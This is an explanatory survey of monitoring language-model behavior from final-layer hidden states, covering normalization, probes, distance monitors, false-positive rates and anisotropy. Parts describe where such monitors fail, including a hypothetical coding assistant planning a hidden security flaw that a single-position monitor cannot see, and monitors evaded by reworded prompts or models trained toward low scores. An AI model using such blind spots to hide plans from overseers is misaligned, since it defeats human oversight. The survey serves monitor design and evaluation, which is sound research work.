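# Final-layer representation geometry as a signal for monitoring language model behavior

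## The final layer and the monitors that read it

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model computes a long vector of numbers and converts it into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Companies that run these models often also run monitors, which are procedures that score a conversation or a token and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold. Many monitors read only the text. Others read the model's internal vectors, in the hope that these carry information about a bad output that the text lacks.

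The last internal vector before the output probabilities is an obvious candidate for monitoring, because the model already computes it for every token and the next token depends on nothing else. It is much less clear whether statistics of these vectors can reliably reveal anomalous, jailbroken or deceptive output. Published results are hard to compare because researchers define "last layer" and "detect" differently.

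### From a token to a probability

Xu (2026) uses the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the" as an example in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first looks up the embedding of the final "the". This embedding is a vector of fixed width, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta used in many of these experiments. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, 32 in that model. In each block, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions (here "poured" and "milk"), and a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes the result at that position alone.

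Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* is one of several papers that write this out; in slightly simplified form its equations (2025) for a vector h entering block l are:

a = Attention(Norm(h_l))
m = MLP(Norm(h_l + a))
h_(l+1) = h_l + a + m

Researchers call the running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token position at one layer is a hidden state. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 70B, the blocks' additions shrink sharply relative to the running sum near the middle of the stack and stay small until the last few blocks. The hidden state changes more in those last blocks, so a result from a slightly lower layer may not hold at the last one.

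After the last block comes a normalization. The usual kind, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The unembedding matrix W turns the normalized state u into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function makes them into probabilities:

logits = W u
p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

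The model samples a token from these probabilities or picks the most likely one, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next position. In Xu's sentence, "cup" and "glass" may both have high logits. Raising both by the same amount doesn't affect the choice between them, but a much smaller change in the gap between them can reverse it. The distance a state moves is therefore a poor guide to how much the output changes, which matters for monitors that measure distance. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues showed in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) that anyone with enough of the output probabilities can recover the state up to a linear map.

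### Which vector counts as the last

Xu uses "final hidden state" to mean the vector before the final normalization, while Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use it to mean the vector after. The division inside RMSNorm puts every state on the surface of a sphere, and the learned weights then stretch that sphere in the same way for every input. If two states point in the same direction but one is ten times as long, normalization makes them practically identical, so a monitor that scores the length of the state can tell them apart only before normalization. Normalized states still differ somewhat in length because the learned weights stretch some directions more than others, but these differences depend on a state's direction, not its original length.

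Hidden states from before and after the final normalization are easy to confuse in software. In the widely used Hugging Face code for Llama and Qwen2 models, the last entry in the list of hidden states comes after the final normalization, while the outputs of all earlier blocks come before it, as Tsatsos documents in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). The difference between the last two entries therefore combines the effects of the last block and the normalization.

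Monitors also differ in which token positions they read. A chat consists of the user's words, a few template tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the tokens the model generates. Each token has its own final-layer state. A monitor can read the last token of the user's message, the last token of the whole prompt, every generated token, or an average over some span of tokens. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a state at the end of the prompt can at most help predict the answer.

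The choice of token position can change a monitor's accuracy substantially, and the better position depends on the dataset. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear classifiers on the residual stream after the last block of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on datasets absent from training. Moving the readout from the last user token to the last prompt token, a shift of a few template tokens, cut accuracy on LLMail, a set of prompt-injection attacks, from 71% to 29%, but raised it on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 43% to 65%.

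Reading more token positions can recover harmful requests that a last-token monitor misses, but it can also cause false alarms. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) studied classifiers that read only the last prompt token. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they caught 95.0% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 72.2% of the same requests inside jailbreak templates. Doda could locate the original request in 87 of the missed prompts, and in all 87 the same classifier flagged the request's own tokens. But when Doda took the highest score over all token positions, the classifier flagged every jailbreak and also every harmless prompt in the test set.

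Other evidence suggests that the choice of layer and token matters less. For classifiers that detect deception in Gemma-2-9B-IT, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variation in performance to the layer and 0.6% to the choice of tokens, against 70.6% to the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training. These figures conflict with Fomin's less than they seem to, because most of the token choices compared were averages over overlapping stretches of one response, such as the first five tokens or the first ten, while Fomin compared two single positions on either side of the template. *Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025), which reads the final layer of the reasoning model QwQ-32B at the token that ends its thinking, reports the same qualitative picture at layer 32 as at layer 64, the last. The choice of layer and position sometimes decides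 the result and sometimes barely affects it, and there seems to be no way to tell in advance, so a result from one layer and position may not hold at others. Many researchers use earlier layers instead of the last. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), for example, reads three models about two-thirds of the way up, where a linear boundary best separates malicious from benign prompts.

### Three ways to score a state

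The simplest monitors compute a single summary statistic, such as the length of a vector or the entropy of the next-token distribution (how evenly the probability spreads over the vocabulary). In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the unembedding matrix to hidden states at eight depths of three models and computed the entropy at each prompt token. They summarized the resulting series by its mean, maximum and trend along the prompt. Mean entropy separated harmful from harmless prompts best at the final layer, while the trend did better at intermediate depth.

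A distance monitor scores a hidden state by how far it falls outside the region occupied by states from conversations known to be fine. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) fitted a multivariate normal distribution to final-layer states from safe conversations and used the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the safe states vary along it. The states in their main experiments came from a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, so they measured the geometry of the guard model's representations rather than those of the model that wrote the responses.

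A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained on labeled examples of the two classes it separates. It takes the dot product of the state x and a learned weight vector w, then adds an offset b: score = w·x + b. The main practical difference from a distance monitor is that this score doesn't change when x moves perpendicular to w, so a probe can miss a failure absent from its training set. A distance monitor reacts to unusual movement in any direction, so it can raise an alarm over a change of subject.

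### Three things to detect

A conversation is anomalous if it is unlike some reference data. That data has to be named, because the same conversation may be anomalous for one monitor and routine for another. Feng and colleagues distinguish anomaly from safety. A guard model checks whether a conversation is safe, while an anomaly detector checks whether anything like it has come up before.

A jailbreak induces a model to comply with a request that its safety training is meant to block. Experiments on "jailbreak detection" often check only whether the request is forbidden, not whether the model complies. Nikolenko and colleagues, for example, compared harmful prompts with harmless ones without checking whether any prompt produced a harmful answer. A detector of harmful prompts is useful, but it will flag a prompt just as readily when the model refuses.

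Whether an output is deceptive depends on what the model represents as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying, which is making a false statement while believing it false, though everyday usage also requires an intent to mislead. A model trained to call the sky green may be lying by the paper's definition, but it may also have come to represent the sky as green, or have learned the phrase as a reflex without believing it false. The output is false in all three cases, so falsity alone cannot serve as the label for deception.

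One target can occur without the others. A jailbroken model can give honest instructions for making a weapon, and a deceptive reply about a failed software test can look like an ordinary reply. A monitor's success at detecting one target is therefore little evidence that it can detect the others.

### Error rates when bad conversations are rare

A monitor's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its recall is the share of bad cases it flags. Lowering the score threshold for flagging raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the probability that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

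Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate. The monitor catches 50 of the harmful conversations, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only roughly 1 in 200 flagged conversations is harmful.

That monitor could have an AUROC of 0.95. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and their means are d standard deviations apart, then AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Recall of 50% at 1% FPR implies d = 2.33, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. With the same distributions, a stricter threshold that cuts the FPR to 0.005% leaves about 50 false alarms, but it also lowers recall to about 6%, or six bad conversations out of 100. Whether these error rates are tolerable depends on what follows a flag. Ten thousand false alarms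 may be acceptable if each one triggers an automatic re-check that takes little compute, but not if each one suspends an account.

Overlooking the rarity of the bad cases is known as the base-rate fallacy, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) guards against it by reporting precision, the share of flags that are correct, at an assumed base rate of 8%. Real monitors show the same gap between ranking and use:

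- *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that, with attacks at 2% of cases, raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%.
- In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combines activations with observable behavior reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, yet caught only 64% of bad cases at a threshold certified for 5% FPR. That is five times the FPR of the worked example.

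*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that detectors should be judged at the operating point where they will run. Recall at a 1% false positive rate is a common choice.

Even that figure depends on which harmless cases were used to measure it. One of Nikolenko and colleagues' trend scores, at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged an AUROC of 0.941 when the harmless prompts were ordinary, but 0.348, which is worse than chance, when they were written to resemble harmful ones. Feng and colleagues combined a guard model with Mahalanobis distance, both built on Gemma 2 9B, and set a threshold at 1% FPR on familiar safe conversations. At that threshold, the combination flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. If one in a hundred conversations on the imagined service were in an equally unfamiliar language, false alarms would roughly double.

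### What has to be true

For final-layer monitoring to be reliable, five claims must hold together.

1. The information is there. If earlier blocks represent a deception and the last ones discard it as irrelevant to the next token, no statistic of the final state will bring it back.
2. Normal states have a describable shape, stable enough that a threshold chosen on last month's traffic still means the same thing today. A probe can manage with less, since it needs only a boundary between labeled groups, but its threshold also presumes that harmless states stay where they were.
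3. Misbehavior departs from that shape, and by enough to stand out at an FPR well under 1%.
4. Harmless novelty does not depart from it in the same way, whether the novelty is a new language, an odd hobby or a software tool released last week.
5. The departure survives attempts to hide it, by a user who rewords a prompt until the score drops or by a model whose training has rewarded low scores.

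## What one final-layer state can and cannot contain

Simple algebra shows that a single final-layer state, taken after the final normalization, contains exactly the same information as the next-token probabilities. A monitor that reads only this state is therefore limited to that information.

### Recovering the state from the probabilities

Let u be the normalized state, with D coordinates, and let w_i be the row of the unembedding matrix W that belongs to token i. The logit of token i is w_i·u, and the softmax function gives it the log-probability

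log p_i = w_i·u − log Z

where Z is the sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary. Z depends on every token at once, but it has the same value for all of them, so it cancels in the difference between any two tokens:

log p_i − log p_k = (w_i − w_k)·u

The right-hand side is linear in u. Fix token k as a reference and take D other tokens. Their log-probability differences from k form the vector A u, where the matrix A has rows w_i − w_k. If A is invertible, multiplying by its inverse gives back u exactly, so D + 1 probabilities are enough to recover u, or 4,097 of the roughly 128,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. Nazir and colleagues use a theorem with this argument at its core to reconstruct hidden prompts. Someone who doesn't know W can't undo A, but still obtains A u, a linear image of the state.

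For example, suppose a toy model has two hidden dimensions and a vocabulary of four tokens. The sentence is again "She poured the milk into the", and the normalized state is u = (1.4, 0.2).

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 1) | 3 | 0.644 |
| glass | (1, 3) | 2 | 0.237 |
| bowl | (1, −2) | 1 | 0.087 |
| sink | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.032 |

An observer who sees only the probabilities can use "sink" as the reference and compute log(0.644/0.032) = 3.0 for "cup" and log(0.237/0.032) = 2.0 for "glass". If the observer also knows W, they can find the state (a, b) by solving 2a + b = 3 and a + 3b = 2, which has the single solution (1.4, 0.2). They don't need the probability of "bowl", because it follows from the other three.

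The method fails if the chosen tokens are redundant. If the row for "glass" had been (4, 2), twice the row for "cup", the second equation would have repeated the first, and the observer would have needed "bowl" after all. Nazir and colleagues found that their method worked better with D + 100 random tokens than with the first D tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first D have nearly dependent rows.

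Any linear probe on the normalized final-layer state computes a weighted sum of log-probability ratios between tokens, plus an offset. This follows from the same algebra and holds for full-size models as well as the toy model. In the toy model, a probe that reads the first coordinate of u computes (3 × 3.0 − 2.0)/5 = 1.4, a weighted sum of two log-probability ratios.

### What a monitor at one position can miss

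Since u determines the probabilities and the probabilities determine u, a monitor that reads u at one position cannot detect a plan or belief that leaves the next-token distribution unchanged. This is an inference from the theorem, not an experimental finding. For example, a coding assistant might plan to insert a security flaw twenty lines later. If its next-token probabilities at the start of the file's first import statement are the same with or without that plan, its final-layer state there is also the same.

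The plan could still reach later tokens through the lower layers. At each block, attention reads the states that entered that block at earlier positions. The output of the last block feeds only the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, so later positions never read it. A plan can therefore pass from token to token without appearing in any final-layer state until it affects a word.

Taken strictly, the limit almost never applies. A model with fixed weights computes its plan from the text so far, so two different plans require two different texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different texts almost surely produce different final states at their last token. The proof treats the state as a smooth function of the model's weights and shows that the weights that give two texts the same state form a set of measure zero,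 which random initialization followed by gradient descent avoids with probability one. In the paper's experiments, no two states coincided among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. In practice, a plan may still change the distribution too little for a monitor to distinguish the change from ordinary variation.

The next-token distribution can also carry a good deal of information that is irrelevant to the answer, in the logits of low-ranked tokens. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for a one-word reply on whether some object was present. They then trained linear probes on the logits for that word to estimate how many other objects the image contained, which no question mentioned. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the baseline error was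 2.00 objects. The error was 1.78 for a probe on the top two logits, essentially "yes" and "no", but 0.84 for a probe on the top 500 to 600, not far from the 0.60 achieved from the best hidden layer.

Whether final-layer states also carry information about plans depends on the plan. A model writing English has to choose between "a" and "an" before the word that determines the choice, so its next-token distribution at that point has to reflect a later word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) fitted linear maps from the hidden state at the article's position to the state one token later. In late layers, the maps' predictions of the word after the article reached about 90% agreement with the model's own top five predictions, far higher than for randomly chosen tokens. Most plans don't constrain the next word so tightly. *How Far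 Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) used last-layer states to predict each of the next eight tokens of a model's reasoning and found that accuracy fell with distance, especially on questions of factual knowledge. It found longer foresight only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern, such as computing parity.

Two other papers differ on which layers best reveal plans, but their results are compatible because the first measures what steers later text and the second measures what correlates with it. *ParaScopes* (2025) mixed the activations of two examples, layer by layer, and found that layers 60% to 80% of the way up had the most influence on the topic of the coming paragraph. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that last-layer computations retain the most information about the final states of both immediate and future tokens. Correlation is enough for a monitor, but the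 second result concerns blocks of computation at several positions, not one state.

Reading more positions weakens the limit. A plan can affect the text only by changing some next-token distribution, so a monitor that reads every generated token will eventually have some sign of any plan that does, though perhaps only while the model is writing the harmful part. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) defines a matrix that helps show what one position leaves out. The matrix has a row for each possible history and a set of columns for each possible continuation, and its entries are the logits that follow that history and continuation. A single final-layer state supplies only the part of its row where the continuation is empty. The sabotaging assistant and an honest one might have the same logits there but different logits in the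 columns for twenty lines later. In OLMo-7B and other models, much smaller sets of numbers approximate large samples of this matrix well, but this doesn't follow from the theorem about single tokens, and it doesn't imply that those numbers are all contained in one final-layer state.

Nazir and colleagues reconstructed more hidden prompts when they also used distributions from later positions. For Llama 2 Chat, a system given the distribution at one generation step reconstructed 24.3% of hidden prompts exactly. The figure rose to 40.5% with 16 steps, and to 51.1% for a version trained on 32 steps and tested on 64. Part of the gain comes from the model repeating or paraphrasing the prompt in its answer, which a text monitor could also detect.

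### The length that normalization removes

The theorem covers the state after normalization, but many monitors read the state before normalization, when it still has its original length. RMSNorm removes only that length, which is one degree of freedom in a state with 4,096 coordinates. LayerNorm, an older normalization used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it removes two.

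Nothing in the model uses the state's overall scale after the last block, so training never directly rewards storing information there. The scale may still correlate with something useful, and one such correlation has a known mechanism. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons in the last block that have large output weights yet barely affect any logit directly. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions in the state have almost no effect on the logits, and these neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. This makes the state longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number, which shrinks every other component and therefore all the logits. The distribution flattens while the ranking of the tokens stays almost the same. The paper reports such neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B.

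Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the mechanism in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the division by each state's standard deviation with division by a constant, fine-tuned GPT-2 models to adapt, and found that the neurons no longer had their effect. So a monitor that scores the raw length of a final-layer state is partly measuring how confident the model is about its next token, which the probabilities already show.

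Normalization also limits which outputs a model can produce at all. The unembedding matrix turns the stretched sphere of normalized states (a shape that already rules out an exactly Gaussian distribution) into an ellipsoid in the space of logits, which Finlayson and colleagues call the model's ellipse. In the toy model, with all learned weights equal to 1, RMSNorm forces a² + b² = 2. Write x and y for the log-probability ratios of "cup" and "glass" to "sink". Substituting the solution for a and b gives

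2x² − 2xy + y² = 10

The observed pair (3, 2) satisfies this equation. The pair (3, 3) does not, so no prompt can make this model produce it.

Real models' outputs fall very slightly inside their ellipse, because the normalization formula adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Finlayson and colleagues generated outputs from Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss and measured how far each output lay from each model's ellipse. The true source was still always closest, by several orders of magnitude, even when the alternative was a late training checkpoint of the same Olmo model. Forging such an output without the weights is hard, because fitting the ellipse of a model the size of Llama 3 8B requires about 8.4 million outputs and an amount of computation that grows with the sixth power of the state's width.

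The ellipse is therefore a good test of which model produced an output, but it can't show how that model is behaving, because honest answers, lies and jailbroken answers from the same weights all fall on the same surface. A behavior monitor has to use a state's position on that surface.

### Information that is hard to read

Two representations can hold the same information without being equally easy to use. An encrypted file, for example, holds the same information as the original but is unreadable without the key. The result of Nikolaou and colleagues is an extreme case. If a final-layer state determines the whole text before it, then it contains every lie in that text, but only someone who can work backward from the state can find them. Their recovery algorithm needs the states at all positions. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then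 moves on to the second. It recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small, but they leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also concludes that the difficulty is computational, since the correct answer is unique.

The format can matter even when, by the theorem, no information is lost. Nazir and colleagues compared a system that took raw log-probabilities from one generation step with one that took the compact linear version. The compact version raised exact recovery from 17.0% to 24.3% for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 26.6% to 27.0% for the base model. Rounding the probabilities also loses the directions that barely affect the logits, which a probe attached to the state can read directly.

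A practical monitor needs a simple classifier that can extract the right signal from a realistic number of examples. In the image experiments, probes beat chance with as few as 100 training queries and improved little beyond about 5,000. But deception is harder to define than object counting, and labeled examples of it are harder to get.

### What changes in a guard model

The theorem also applies to a guard model that answers by generating a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Training pushes a safety judgment into the guard model's last layer, and its distribution over the next token is that judgment. In a text generator, a safety judgment shows up only so far as it affects the next word. Success with a guard model's final layer, as in the experiments of Feng and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that a generator's final layer would work equally well.

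The theorem fails for a guard model with a two-class output instead of a vocabulary. Two logits give only one log-probability ratio, so the verdict reveals the state along one direction, and the thousands of other directions may hold information that the verdict omits. In either design, the guard model reads only the conversation, so it has no access to a belief or plan inside the generator that has left no trace in the text.

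### The shape of ranked logits

Some monitors ignore which tokens are likely and look only at how the probability is spread. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, found that this spread has a very regular form. They sorted the logits at each position from highest to lowest and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of the rank r:

logit at rank r ≈ μ − α log r

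The line explained about 99% of the variation among the top 2,000 logits in ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, run on passages from ten books. Its average slope α ranged from 1.41 to 1.70. At a slope of 1.6, the second-ranked token is about a third as likely as the first, and the tenth is about 2.5% as likely.

We can learn little about language models from the good fit, because sorted random numbers from a normal distribution fit a line equally well. The slope is more informative. It was about 0.2 in untrained Pythia models and rose during training, mostly early on. Steeper slopes went with lower entropy, meaning greater certainty, in all 40 combinations of model and book. But the average correlation was only −0.33, or −0.29 including positions where the line fit poorly. A correlation of −0.33 means the slope accounts for about 11% of the variation in entropy.

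The slope has a more basic weakness as a monitoring signal than this modest correlation, because sorting the logits discards the identity of the tokens. A model that assigns 90% probability to starting its reply with "Sorry" and one that assigns 90% to "Sure" can have exactly the same ranked logits, and so the same slope and entropy. The full final-layer state easily distinguishes the two cases.

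## How unevenly final-layer states are spread

Final-layer states are usually anisotropic, meaning unevenly spread across directions, which makes the cosine similarity between them harder to interpret. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Researchers use "anisotropic" for two different properties. The states may share a large mean, so that the whole cloud of points lies to one side of the origin, or the cloud may be much longer in a few directions than in the rest, wherever its center lies. Subtracting the mean removes the offset but not the stretching, so a monitor's designer has to know which property a published measurement refers to.

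### A shared mean

The usual measure of a shared mean is the average cosine similarity over random pairs of states. Suppose every state is a fixed mean vector of length m plus independent noise with variance s² in each of d dimensions. The noise in two different states cancels on average, so their expected dot product is m². The expected squared length of one state is m² + ds². The average cosine is therefore about

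m² / (m² + ds²)

With m = 95, s = 1 and d = 1,000, the average cosine is 9,025/10,025, or about 0.90. Any two states look nearly parallel, even though the states vary equally in every direction around their mean. Subtracting that mean brings the average cosine down to about zero.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also uses a more direct measure, the mean-norm ratio, which divides the length of the average state by the average length of a state. In the example, the ratio is 95/√10,025, or about 0.95, which is roughly the square root of the average cosine.

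The division matters because the length of the mean is uninformative by itself. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) compared the input embeddings of six models and described GPT-OSS-120B as about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model, excluding the smallest, because GPT-OSS-120B's mean vector has length 22. But its average pairwise cosine is only 0.05, while the small SmolLM2-135M reaches 0.45 with a mean of length 2.2. GPT-OSS-120B's mean is long, but its individual vectors are much longer. Because the comparison concerns input embeddings, it isn't evidence about final-layer states.

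Once the mean is gone, the average cosine says almost nothing about the shape of the cloud. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves this in one line. Let v_1, ..., v_K be K vectors after subtracting their own average. They sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

0 = Σ |v_k|² + Σ_(j≠k) v_j·v_k

If K vectors of length r sum to zero, then their squared lengths plus the dot products over all ordered pairs of different vectors also sum to zero. The squared lengths total Kr², and the dot products total K(K − 1)r² times the average cosine. The average cosine must therefore be −1/(K − 1), however the vectors are arranged. For 1,000 vectors, that is about −0.001.

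When K vectors of equal length sum to zero, their average pairwise cosine is always −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For example, if four vectors in a plane point north, south, east and west, two of the six pairs have cosine −1 and the other four have cosine 0, so the average is −1/3. If two vectors point east and two point west, all four lie on a line, but the average is still −1/3, because two pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1. The spread of the individual cosines does distinguish the two arrangements. If the lengths are unequal, the identity still holds for the average dot product divided by the mean squared length, but no longer exactly for the average cosine. Abrahao used the identity to retract a claim, made in an earlier version of the same paper, that an average near −1/(K − 1) was evidence of a highly symmetric learned structure.

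### A stretched cloud

To measure stretching, researchers look at how the variance divides among directions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, compute the covariance matrix of centered states, whose eigenvalues are the variances along the cloud's principal axes. If p_i is the share of the total variance on axis i, then

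effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective rank is d if all d axes have equal variance and 1 if a single axis has all of it. Another measure of unevenness is the exponent α of a fitted power law, in which the variance on axis i is proportional to i^(−α). A larger α means the variance is spread less evenly across the axes.

States can have an average cosine of zero and still be spread very unevenly. For example, a cloud in 1,000 dimensions that is centered on the origin, with variance 9,000 along one axis and 1 along each of the others, has an effective rank of only 2.8, compared with 1,000 for the cloud in the earlier example. Its average cosine is still zero because a state is equally likely to point in either direction along the long axis.

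Papers calculate effective rank with different formulas, and the choice of formula can change the result more than the choice of model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) applies the same entropy formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Taking square roots makes the long axis less dominant, which raises the effective rank of the stretched cloud to about 737. A third common measure, the number of axes needed to cover 98% of the variance, gives about 800. So an effective rank from one paper can't serve as a reference value for a monitor that uses another formula.

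Real models can also have one kind of anisotropy without the other. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but covering 98% of the variance took 3,477 axes in OPT-6.7B and only 2 in Qwen3-8B. They counted axes at the layer where representations of different languages overlapped most, so the figures don't describe the last layer, but they show that clouds with the same average cosine can have very different shapes. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports average cosine alongside IsoScore, which measures how evenly the cloud spreads across its dimensions and doesn't change if the mean moves.

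### What the last layer looks like

Much of this literature goes back to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019), which measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in the 12-layer version of GPT-2. The average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh subtracted this random-pair average from every score because raw cosines can't be interpreted without a baseline. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of a word means that the model represents them almost identically if random pairs average 0, but that they are less alike than the average random pair if random pairs average 0.99.

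Not every model has a value as extreme as GPT-2's. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million non-embedding parameters, and found low average cosine among final-layer states at the last token of each input. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared last-token states from different prompts at every layer except the last. The average cosine was around 0.2 in a Llama model and a Mistral model and around 0.8 in a Pythia model, with little change from layer to layer. The average also depends on which pairs of states are compared. The same paper notes that an earlier study found cosines rising through the layers of Llama, but that study compared tokens within one prompt, which share much of their context.

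Measurements of the middle layers also don't carry over to the last layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the axes needed to cover fixed shares of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the number collapsed to very few in the middle layers and grew again in the very last ones. Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 compressed gradually instead. The collapse coincided with a few very large coordinates. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The two axes that Holmström and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B may be the same kind of middle-layer effect.

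Kulkarni and colleagues also warn against studying the unembedding matrix in place of the final-layer states it multiplies. In their models, small training batches and weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights) sharply lowered the matrix's effective rank. The effective rank of the states was higher, varied much less, and correlated little with the matrix's.

### Competing explanations

The oldest explanation is token frequency. During training, each step moves the unembedding row w_i of token i by

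−η (p_i − y_i) u

where η is the learning rate, p_i the predicted probability, u the normalized final-layer state, and y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. A rare token is almost never correct, so nearly every step pushes its row away from the current state. Thousands of rare tokens receive the same pushes and drift together. A state that points against their drift lowers all their logits at once, which is usually right, so the states have a reason to acquire a shared component as well. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, summarize earlier work along these lines, which found that removing the mean left the representations almost perfectly even.

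Godey and colleagues doubt that token frequency fully explains the uneven spread. Models that read and write single bytes or characters have no long tail of rare vocabulary items, but those they tested had high average cosine similarity in at least one layer, and some exceeded the token-based models. Speech transformers, which take audio instead of text, averaged at least 0.2 in every layer. In most convolutional image networks, which lack attention, the states were spread almost evenly.

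To look for a mechanism behind anisotropy, Godey and colleagues added the same vector to all inputs of an untrained transformer block. As they made the vector larger, attention became sharper, meaning it put more weight on fewer positions. In training checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and key vectors (the two vectors whose dot product sets an attention score) drifted along a common line while attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues infer that a need for sharp attention produces the drift. The evidence is consistent with this, but the checkpoint data are correlational, and two of their vision transformers had little anisotropy despite using attention.

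*Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports a more direct counterexample. The large Pythia models have evenly spread embeddings, and their final normalization develops during training in a way that produces this evenness. The average cosine of 0.8 in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* doesn't contradict this, because that paper left out the last layer. Pythia uses LayerNorm, which adds a learned constant vector after rescaling and can therefore cancel a shared mean. If that is what happens, a monitor would measure a strong shared direction just before Pythia's final normalization and hardly any just after it. RMSNorm adds no constant, so it can reduce a shared mean only by shrinking the coordinates where that mean is large.

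Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* that the unevenness arises because grammatical regularities confine representations to a few directions locally, and training then amplifies those directions. To test for amplification, they found the main directions of variation in early activations of ten models and compared the gradients along them with gradients along the same number of other directions. At the input to the last layer of OLMo-1B, squared gradient per dimension was 66 times as large along the main directions as along the others early in training, and 27 times as large late in training. In EuroBERT-210m the ratio fell from 19 to 1.7, and the late value was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

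Part of this result follows from the algebra. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is a sum of products of the layer's inputs and output gradients, so weight gradients tend to be larger in directions where the input varies more. The experiment therefore supports a feedback loop that preserves unevenness, but it doesn't show that syntax started it. Bernas and colleagues find the effect strongest in early and middle layers, and suggest that the training objective reshapes the final layers more.

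### Outlier dimensions and frequent words

The most direct evidence about the last layer concerns a few coordinates. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words each and read the last-layer state after the final normalization. They ranked the absolute values of all coordinates over all passages and called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median value fell in the top 1%. Each model had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions out of several thousand coordinates.

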